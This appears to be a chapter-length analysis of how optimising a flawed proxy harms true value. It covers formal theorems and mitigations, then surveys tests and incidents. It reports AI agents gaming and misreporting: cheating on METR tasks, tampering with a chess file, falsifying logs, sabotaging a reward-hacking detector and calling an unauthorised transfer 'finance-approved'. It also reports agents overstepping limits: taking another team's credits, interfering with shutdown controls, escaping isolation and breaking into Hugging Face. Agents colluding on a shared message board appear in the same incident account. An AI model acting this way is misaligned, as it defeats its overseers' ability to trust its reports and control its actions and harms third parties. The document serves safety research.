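*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several features that a person values. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on the proxy.

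In their example, a website ranks posts for its users. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy U counts only revenue and engagement. With an invented starting point and a lower bound of zero for every feature, the site might develop like this:

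| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest U | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in some state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. If an omitted feature were above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to improve a feature the proxy includes, and get a better score.

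They also prove that, under a condition called compactness, optimising any incomplete proxy by any method ends with V at or below any chosen level, however low, if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. Compactness roughly means that if the robot keeps pushing the world in any one direction, it eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or very bad. If compactness fails, the result does not hold for some incomplete proxies.

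#### Two other conditions

Neth accepts the result about omitted features but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, V is happiness plus beauty, x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The proxy is x alone. Maximising it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where V ≈ 4.25. An agent that starts at (2, 2), where V is 4, raises V slightly even though compactness holds, because beauty (y) can't fall far enough to outweigh the gain in x.

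Compactness also excludes any V with a floor. Neth finds this implausible, because a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two conditions instead:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state where V is at its maximum, some omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state where that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the present.

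Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy can't produce the best feasible state. In the example, that state is x = y ≈ 3.32, where V is 6.64, about 2.4 more than the 4.25 the agent reaches by maximising the proxy. Under Actual Balance, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. This happens if the agent starts at (3, 3), where V falls from 6 to 4.25, but not if it starts at (2, 2).

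Actual Balance plausibly describes many real situations, since people have usually kept some of everything they value. But Neth's results, like those they revise, concern the long run and can't be used to predict when V will start to fall. He also notes that an agent without enough control over the world may never push the omitted features to their minimum, although he thinks it unwise to rely on this.

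#### From omitted features to control

The gardener's authority over the greenhouse could be one of the omitted features. The model would then predict that the agent reduces her authority as far as possible, which amounts to seeking control. But this follows only because the model assumes that every feature uses resources that could go towards the score. Her authority needn't use any of those resources, and her pruning may even raise the score. The model therefore assumes a conflict over control without explaining why one would arise.

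A proxy can also fail because it includes something that doesn't belong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables for her health but dislikes the taste. A program that learns from her choices may infer that she values vegetables for their own sake.

They show that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0. To reach its goal it must pass through a preparatory state, where the reward is −1 per step, and after reaching the goal it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent waits an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it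 gives the preparatory state a reward of 5. Under the proxy, a round trip earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the preparatory state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

This mistake could lead to control-seeking more directly than an omitted feature does. People often choose money, access and authority as means to other things. If a proxy learned from those choices gave them some value of their own, an agent with that proxy as its goal would gather money, access and authority even when it had no use for them. This is an inference from the example, which doesn't involve power.

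### Ordinary errors and enormous ones

Normally distributed errors leave the highest-scoring option the best choice, but other kinds of error can behave very differently.

Suppose half of a huge batch of seedlings are healthy (V = 1) and half are sick (V = 0). Each seedling's score is V plus an independent error, and the agent keeps only those that score above a cut-off. The table shows the percentage of kept seedlings that are healthy. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors have a mean of 1. In the power-law column, the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

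| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 73.1% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73.1% | 57.8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.1% | 50.8% |

With normal errors, very large errors are so rare that a healthy seedling's head start of 1 becomes decisive. With exponential errors, that head start is worth the same at every cut-off above 1, so raising the cut-off further achieves nothing. Power-law errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are much more common, so a score above 100 is almost certainly due to one and the head start hardly matters. With these errors, the agent would do best with a cut-off of 2, and with a very high one it might as well choose at random.

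Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) name these patterns in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Goodhart's law is benign if U and V are no longer correlated among the selected options but V still approaches its maximum, as with the normal errors. It is weak if the expected V stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if V goes to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses "strong" more loosely, for any case where further selection harms V. The power-law column is strong in this looser sense, but Majka and El-Mhamdi would call it weak because the percentage of healthy seedlings falls only to 50%.

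V can go to its minimum only if the errors depend on V. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which options with a low V tend to have the largest errors, so selecting for a high U increasingly picks the worst options. In this example, a lighter tail makes V fall faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. *On Goodhart's law* also describes a case where V falls without limit, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of V.

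It also gives a rough guide to how selective someone can be when errors follow a power law. If ρ is the correlation between U and V before selection, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of options than

$$\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, this is about half of the options. At 0.99 it is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A proxy that looks excellent in ordinary data may therefore allow very little selection.

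#### When the agent changes the errors

A simulation in *On Goodhart's law* shows how large errors might arise. A program recommends content to a user whose preferences shift towards whatever she has already seen. Its designers choose among versions of the program using a measure that underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with her true satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version had 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, and the paper presents it as suggestive rather than as evidence about real platforms.

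The greenhouse agent likewise creates a huge error when it installs the filter, and data collected before the agent could reach the camera would not reveal this.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes will lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They calculate how much information about V a designer would have to put into U to prevent this.

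Their definition of catastrophe compares acting at random with skilfully pursuing a random objective. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm, but a highly capable robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The average value is much higher in the first case than in the second. The safety threshold, t, lies between the two averages, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic.

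The theorem gives a minimum for the information, I, that U must contain about V if the agent's average performance is to reach the threshold:

$$I(V;U) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[\,t\log_2\frac{t}{b} + (1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-b}\,\right]$$

Here the baseline b is the average value from the best random objective plus half its standard deviation. The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome with the highest average. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, U needs at least 2.33 million bits.

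#### Where the bound comes from

In a simple example, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and 1 in 100 is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to bring about the outcomes in only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest U.

If U contained no information about V, that outcome would be safe 1% of the time. For the outcome to be safe half the time, U must contain an average of at least 2.33 bits about which outcomes in the group are safe. The designer has to provide this information for every group, because any of them might be the attainable one. Knowing what is safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the million groups together require at least 2.33 million bits. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, which must list a safe alternative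 for each case where the preferred outcome is impossible.

People usually teach an AI system their preferences by choosing between pairs of answers. Each choice supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million choices, which would take up only about 290 kilobytes. Whether this requirement is prohibitive depends on p and b, which nobody has measured for a real system. Marklund and colleagues think the true requirement is vastly larger. For an agent that maintains software, a single outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

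#### An agent that runs a power grid

In one hypothetical example, an agent maintains the code for an electricity grid. Its proxy goal is to keep power cuts rare while the code passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Power cuts become less frequent, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

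The danger comes from competence, because an agent that acted at random would hardly ever get a change to the code accepted, let alone cause a blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers can usually fix a particular fault once they notice it, but argue that there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

#### The independence assumptions

The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. This is unrealistic, since someone who knows that 99 healthy plants are good can infer that 98 are nearly as good. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which groups outcomes of equal value into cells and assumes only that the values of different cells are independent. The bound is the same except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that p may be no higher than before, because similar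 outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

However, a cell such as "the greenhouse stays much as it is" is almost always attainable. If p is close to 1, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2.33 bits. If this cell is a special case because people already know it to be acceptable, its value doesn't come from the same distribution as the others, and the theorem doesn't apply.

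The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is independent of its value. People have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so outcomes that are easy to reach from the present are probably better than average. These objections weaken the claim that a designer must specify an enormous amount to avoid disaster. But the claim could still hold for an agent that can reach states far from anything people have experienced, where neither familiarity nor people's past arrangement of the world helps.

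Even if every assumption held, the theorem would support a conclusion about catastrophe rather than control. An agent could fall below the threshold without acquiring resources or resisting anyone, as the grid agent does with access it already has. That agent does take over part of its measuring process by editing the simulator, but Marklund and colleagues chose this as an example rather than deriving it from the theorem.

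### Stopping early

Gao and colleagues studied how the target changes as optimisation increases. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, so that its scores could serve as V, and trained other reward models on its judgements to serve as U. They then optimised a language model against U and measured how far it had moved from its original behaviour. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two policies assign the same probabilities to every action and grows as they differ. When they optimised by picking the best of n answers, the gain in V approximately followed

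$$\Delta V = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve rises to a peak and then falls.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, V peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. V would return to its starting level at d = 5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 200 billion. Erasing the gain in V by selecting from random samples is therefore slow in this example, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from where it started.

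If V rises and then falls, designers can stop training near the peak. Neth similarly recommends, for any proxy, stopping once V starts to fall, looking for a better proxy and starting again. People only need to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse. He admits that even this can be difficult, because some effects take a long time to appear and others may have a different cause. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony would have had to wait about a century to see production fall.

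Stopping a training run is different from stopping an agent at work. During training, the designers can save copies of a system and keep the best one, and the system usually can't affect their choice. An agent at work that is pursuing a high score gains by preventing people from stopping it at the peak of V. Early stopping therefore limits the damage from a bad proxy only if the agent can't or won't resist.

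#### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can change the robot's proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. If the robot might sacrifice a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in score, she can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, she can do better by giving it a proxy made up of the features that currently add the most to V for the resources they use.

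In Neth's example, at x = 1 and y = 4, spending a small amount of resources on happiness adds eight times as much to V as spending the same amount on beauty. Happiness is therefore a good proxy for now. An efficient agent could raise V from 5 to 6.64 by moving to x = y ≈ 3.32, after which the person should change the proxy or stop.

The guarantee requires that the robot doesn't change the world faster than the human can react or prevent her from changing its proxy. So this method can keep a proxy useful under continued optimisation only if the agent already doesn't resist correction. Neth adds that the method requires someone to measure every feature and its effect on V, in which case there would be little need for a proxy.

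### Choosing at random among good plans

Quantilisation limits optimisation without anyone having to notice that V is falling. The agent starts with a base distribution, which is a trusted way to generate plans, such as copying what people usually do. It ranks the plans by U and chooses at random from the top fraction q, according to their probabilities in the base distribution. No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

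$$P_q(\text{plan}) \le \frac{P_0(\text{plan})}{q}$$

Suppose that 1 in every 100,000 of the plans people would use to run a greenhouse involves locking out the gardener and covering the camera. An agent that samples from the top 1% of these plans has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing one that does. This bound holds even if those plans score highest, in which case an agent that maximised U would always choose one. It doesn't depend on how large or how common the proxy's errors are.

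Choosing the best of n random plans sets a similar limit, because it makes any given plan at most n times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw. Choosing the best of 100 gives the same limit of 1 in 1,000, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives a limit of 1 in 100.

The limit applies to each choice separately. An agent that makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking control, has a 63% chance of taking control at least once. A smaller q lets the agent find better plans but weakens the limit, and at q = 1 in 100,000 there is no limit left. The base distribution also matters. If it came from another capable planner that took control in 1 of every 50 plans, sampling from the top 1% would put no limit on the chance of taking control.

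Quantilisation therefore keeps control-seeking rare if it was already rare in the base distribution. It doesn't make control less useful for getting a high score, and Turner and Tadepalli's results for agents that don't maximise also suggest this. If the agent happens to choose a plan that locks the gardener out, it may carry out that plan as competently as any other.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

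Designers can also let the agent move away from its base policy but subtract a penalty for the distance. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that chooses a distribution over policies, P, to maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[U] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

Here λ is the optimisation pressure and D_KL is the divergence from the base distribution, P₀. The best choice multiplies the original probability of each policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

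$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda U(\pi)}$$

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) interprets training language models on human feedback as the same kind of exponential reweighting, and warns that this can amplify the faults of a learned reward that differs from true quality.

Unlike quantilisation, this penalty sets no fixed limit on how likely a bad plan can become. Suppose again that the base policy takes control with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Taking control scores 98, and everything else scores 70. The probability of taking control is then:

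| Optimisation pressure λ | Probability of taking control |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 92% |

The change is abrupt because the penalty for always taking control is only ln 100,000, or about 11.5. Once λ times the 28-point gain exceeds that penalty, control becomes the more likely choice. A designer who tested the agent at λ = 0.2 would see almost no sign of what happens at 0.5.

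Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can convey about V, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure makes the agent do better on average than it could with no information. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies aren't all certain to turn out equally good. The theorem establishes only that a suitable combination exists. It doesn't show how to find the right pressure, and it doesn't apply to every proxy.

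#### When errors are heavy-tailed

Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for a case where the penalty fails. If scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small divergence from the base policy and a low true reward.

For example, suppose the base policy scores above u with probability 1/u³. A new policy copies it 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise draws only from the base policy's results that score above a million. This raises the average score by at least about 1,000. The new policy's divergence from the base policy is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹⁸), or about 0.04, so the penalty is negligible. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of about 500,000.

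In the heavy-tailed case, the penalty keeps the agent's behaviour almost unchanged, so V needn't fall much, but the enormous score no longer indicates any improvement. The danger is greater if the results above a million come from taking over the measuring process, since even one such action in 1,000 could be serious. A cap on the recorded score prevents unlimited gains of this kind, but not an abrupt change like the one in the greenhouse, where the score can't exceed 100.

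### Penalising impact

An impact penalty targets an agent's effects on the world, rather than its behaviour as restrictions on policies do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the ideal version, in which the robot improves its proxy while keeping every omitted feature unchanged. If the proxy also gives the correct weights to the features it includes, any gain in U is an equal gain in V. In the website example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6 while revenue and engagement each rose from 2 to about 3.7, raising V from 16 to 19.5.

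They also prove that if a person keeps updating the proxy under this restriction, the process converges on the best feasible state. However, they acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of features. Researchers have therefore tried to restrict changes to the world as a whole. For instance, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 that an AI system should lose a large amount of utility if the world differs from how it would have been without the system.

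Any such penalty needs a measure of impact, and that measure is another proxy. If it measures physical disturbance, an agent can still gain a lot of influence while disturbing very little. Suppose the greenhouse agent loses a point for every pot it moves and every degree by which it changes the temperature. It loses 50 points for moving fifty pots into better light, but none for fitting the filter over the camera and locking the door. An agent that wants the highest total therefore has more reason to raise its score by covering the camera than it had without the penalty.

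The choice of baseline can also give the agent a reason to control its surroundings. If the agent loses points whenever the greenhouse differs from its present state, it gains by stopping the gardener from repotting anything. This reason to keep the world stable comes from the penalty rather than from wanting an informative score. Comparing the greenhouse with how it would have been without the agent avoids this problem. But without the agent many of the plants would have died of thirst, so watering them would count as a large impact.

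Turner has proposed a penalty that tracks power more closely. The agent loses points when it changes its own ability to achieve a set of other goals, even if it never pursues them. The agent would be penalised for locking the door if that let it do things the gardener would have prevented. But this depends on which goals the designers include. If every goal in the set were about arranging pots, and the gardener never interfered with the pots, the agent could lock her out without penalty.

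## What trained AI systems have done to raise or protect a score

Tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how trained AI systems behave when a score is at stake. Researchers call much of this behaviour reward hacking, but that label covers both padding an essay and breaking into another company's computers. Looking at what the system acted on is a better way to judge how much control is involved.

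A system can exploit the task as given, as the greenhouse agent would by letting algae raise its score. It can change how its score is measured, for instance by fitting the filter. It can also act on systems or people beyond the task, for instance by breaking into the camera maker's computers to learn how the greenness program works.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort cases into four levels and expect systems to climb them as they become more capable. At the first level, a system exaggerates surface features, such as length or flattery. At the second, it takes hidden shortcuts, such as inventing the reasoning for a guessed answer. At the third, it manipulates the judge, and at the fourth, it changes the tests, tools or logs. The levels go no further than the measuring process, so there is no separate level for attacks on outsiders.

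### Exploiting the task as given

METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a number. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

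METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the estimate depends heavily on what one does with those runs:

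| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

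METR uses the time horizon to estimate a model's ability, but cheating has made it a poor guide for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a hidden answer doesn't change the scorer or take anything from anyone, so the cheating suggests that the model will try to pass by forbidden means but gives little evidence about whether it would seek control. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

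Some other observations are closer to control of the surroundings. METR noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such overt behaviour, but it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to evade monitoring. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

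### Altering the measuring process

For *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, published in February 2025, Palisade Research gave language models access to a command line and told them to win against a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before acting, often tampered with the game without encouragement, for example by changing the file that stored the position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

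The file determined who was winning, so changing it altered the measuring process. However, the researchers had asked the models to win, and a model could have taken this to mean by any method the computer allowed. The models also had almost no chance of beating the engine with legal moves. The study shows that some models will alter a record when no honest method is likely to succeed. It doesn't show that they would do so if a clear rule forbade it, or if they could win honestly.

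#### What models learn from cheating in training

A model rewarded for cheating in training may also learn other kinds of misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to hack unit tests during reinforcement learning on programming problems. As training went on, the model also became more likely to be deceptive about its tools and to sabotage oversight. Both behaviours became less common in a baseline model, so reinforcement learning in general is less likely to be the cause.

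In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a similar result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks they knew it could cheat on, taken from Anthropic's real training process. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious requests and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of runs.

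The sabotage might have been an attempt to protect undeserved scores, since a weaker detector would help an agent keep them, but another of Anthropic's results makes this explanation less convincing. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Permission to cheat doesn't make a high score less valuable. Cheating against people's wishes may instead have taught the model to disregard their wishes in other situations.

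These studies show that a model can learn to cheat on a test and then undermine oversight elsewhere, which makes small exploits harder to dismiss as harmless. But the models had learned to cheat in training, and Anthropic's researchers had deliberately made the cheats easy to discover, so the results don't establish how often ordinary training has the same effect.

### When a forbidden shortcut is useful

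Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether models break rules when doing so would help them finish a job. They gave ten models seven tasks of the kind that a remote office worker might do at a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. For example:

- An agent whose team was running out of cloud-computing credits could take some from another team without approval.
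- An agent working on a machine that was about to close down could interfere with the shutdown controls.
- An agent checking a ledger could move funds into a restricted reserve so that the audit passed.

The prompts set out the job but didn't mention the shortcut, which the agents could find by exploring the files and tools. Automatic checks on the files and services determined whether an agent had taken it. There were eight variants of every task, and each model attempted each variant three times, which makes 210 runs per variant and 1,680 in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The study gives some results as differences between variants, from which these counts follow:

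| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes, with the agent's existence also at issue | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 37 |

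#### Permitted and useful, or permitted and useless

When the shortcut was permitted, models took it in 17 runs where it helped with the task and in 1 run where it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Permission was the same in both variants, so it can't explain the difference. The result is also evidence against models taking a shortcut merely because it is available.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grid mazes. In mazes with a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Someone who saw only the key-collecting might have concluded that the model was gathering resources.

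The study forbade neither the useful shortcut nor the useless one, so comparing them shows that usefulness affects what models do when they are free to choose, but not that it leads them to break rules. A variant with a forbidden but useless shortcut would have helped to test that, but the study didn't include one.

Models used even the permitted and useful shortcut in only 8% of runs, probably because they seldom needed it. When an honest method was available, they completed the task in 98.9% of the runs with valid results. A low rate of rule-breaking under these conditions is weak evidence of what the same models would do when honest methods fail.

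#### When the honest route is blocked

Blocking the honest route raised the number of runs in which an agent took a forbidden shortcut from 4 (1.9%) to 37 (17.6%). Raising the stakes by describing the job as more urgent in the prompt made no difference.

In one of the blocked tasks, the agent was still 500 cloud credits short after making every approved saving. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, took 500 credits from another team and said the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Most runs, like GPT-5.5's, ended without a shortcut, and models completed the task in only 12% of the valid runs with a blocked route.

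Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that blocking the route also changed the ability an agent needed to get round the block, so the size of the effect is specific to these tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

This supports part of the view that control is useful for many goals, since some agents took other people's resources or overrode controls when that was how to finish the task. It also supports Thorstad's point that agents don't necessarily pursue control just because it is useful, since two highly capable models had the same opportunities and didn't use them.

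Three AI models, one of which was also among the ten tested, audited the 86 cases and judged 83 to be real shortcuts. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the rules or a similar document beforehand. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, though some agents misdescribed what they had done. In one run, Gemini Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

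### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The agents had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

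Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning and actions. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

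The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software through one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Many agents therefore faced the same difficulty as those in the blocked variant of *Instrumental Choices*.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared system. About 1,200 agents joined this exchange, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

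#### A scorer that the agents imagined

The agents soon worked out what answers the test expected. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answers in the wrong way. Hundreds of them then looked for ways to deceive the scorer, change the target software or falsify their own records.

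At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear intent to tamper with their records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, and all the ones the investigators found were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no scorer that read those records, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, the agents spent days trying to control a check that didn't exist. An incentive diagram of the real test would not have predicted this, because what an agent tries to control depends on how it thinks it is scored.

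#### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face stored datasets that might have included records from earlier ExploitGym runs, and these records could have revealed how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer seemed to be the agents' main reason for the attack, ahead of stealing answers.

The investigators had AI models classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier records; an agent could have both labels. When the models had to choose one main motive per agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

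The classifiers also flagged 66 of the 100 agents as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. Many had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help but hoped to find something useful once inside. This resembles Omohundro's and Bostrom's prediction that agents with many different goals will gather resources, although these agents had similar tasks and shared a plan.

The agents' attempts to learn about the scorer also fit Cohen's argument that an advanced agent will investigate what determines its reward. Several agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the message board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. They couldn't benefit from the information by then, and arranging to share it put their own results at risk.

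An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help in this way. Some agents had already seen the expected answer and believed this disqualified them, so they may have felt they had little to lose. One such agent still had a very large budget left when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent removed its own information-gathering program because the program might have made it fail. Concern for their own scores explains some of the agents' choices, but many also shared useful discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

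In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents often acknowledged that they were outside the scope of their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Early press accounts made the attack sound more innocent than the transcripts do. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were just completing a task and may not have considered it cheating.

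The agents frequently worked around automatic security checks, but the searches found only rare and weak signs of them trying to hide from people. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. They sought control over computers and the scoring, but made little apparent effort to escape human oversight or keep themselves running. This fits better with the view that an agent rewarded for a measure will try to take over the measuring than with the view that it will resist correction in general.

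These findings have serious limitations. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI found the transcripts it supplied by searching for signs of the break-in or of message-board use, so the figures don't show how often agents with impossible tasks behave like this. The test also asked agents to break into software, which may have made further break-ins a more obvious option than they would be in an office or a greenhouse.

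### Wanting the score, misreading the task or refusing to give up

An agent might tamper with a scorer because it wants a high score, because it misunderstands what it is allowed to do, or because training has made it reluctant to leave a task unfinished. The evidence so far doesn't clearly distinguish between these explanations.

Some apparent misbehaviour may come from models misunderstanding their instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that studies of shutdown resistance found high rates of sabotage among models working on simple maths problems. Later analysis suggested that ambiguous instructions and prompt wording accounted for much of it. The chess study is open to a similar doubt, and vague rules in *Instrumental Choices* raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14. But misunderstanding is a poor explanation of the Hugging Face attack, because so many agents recognised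 that they were doing something unintended.

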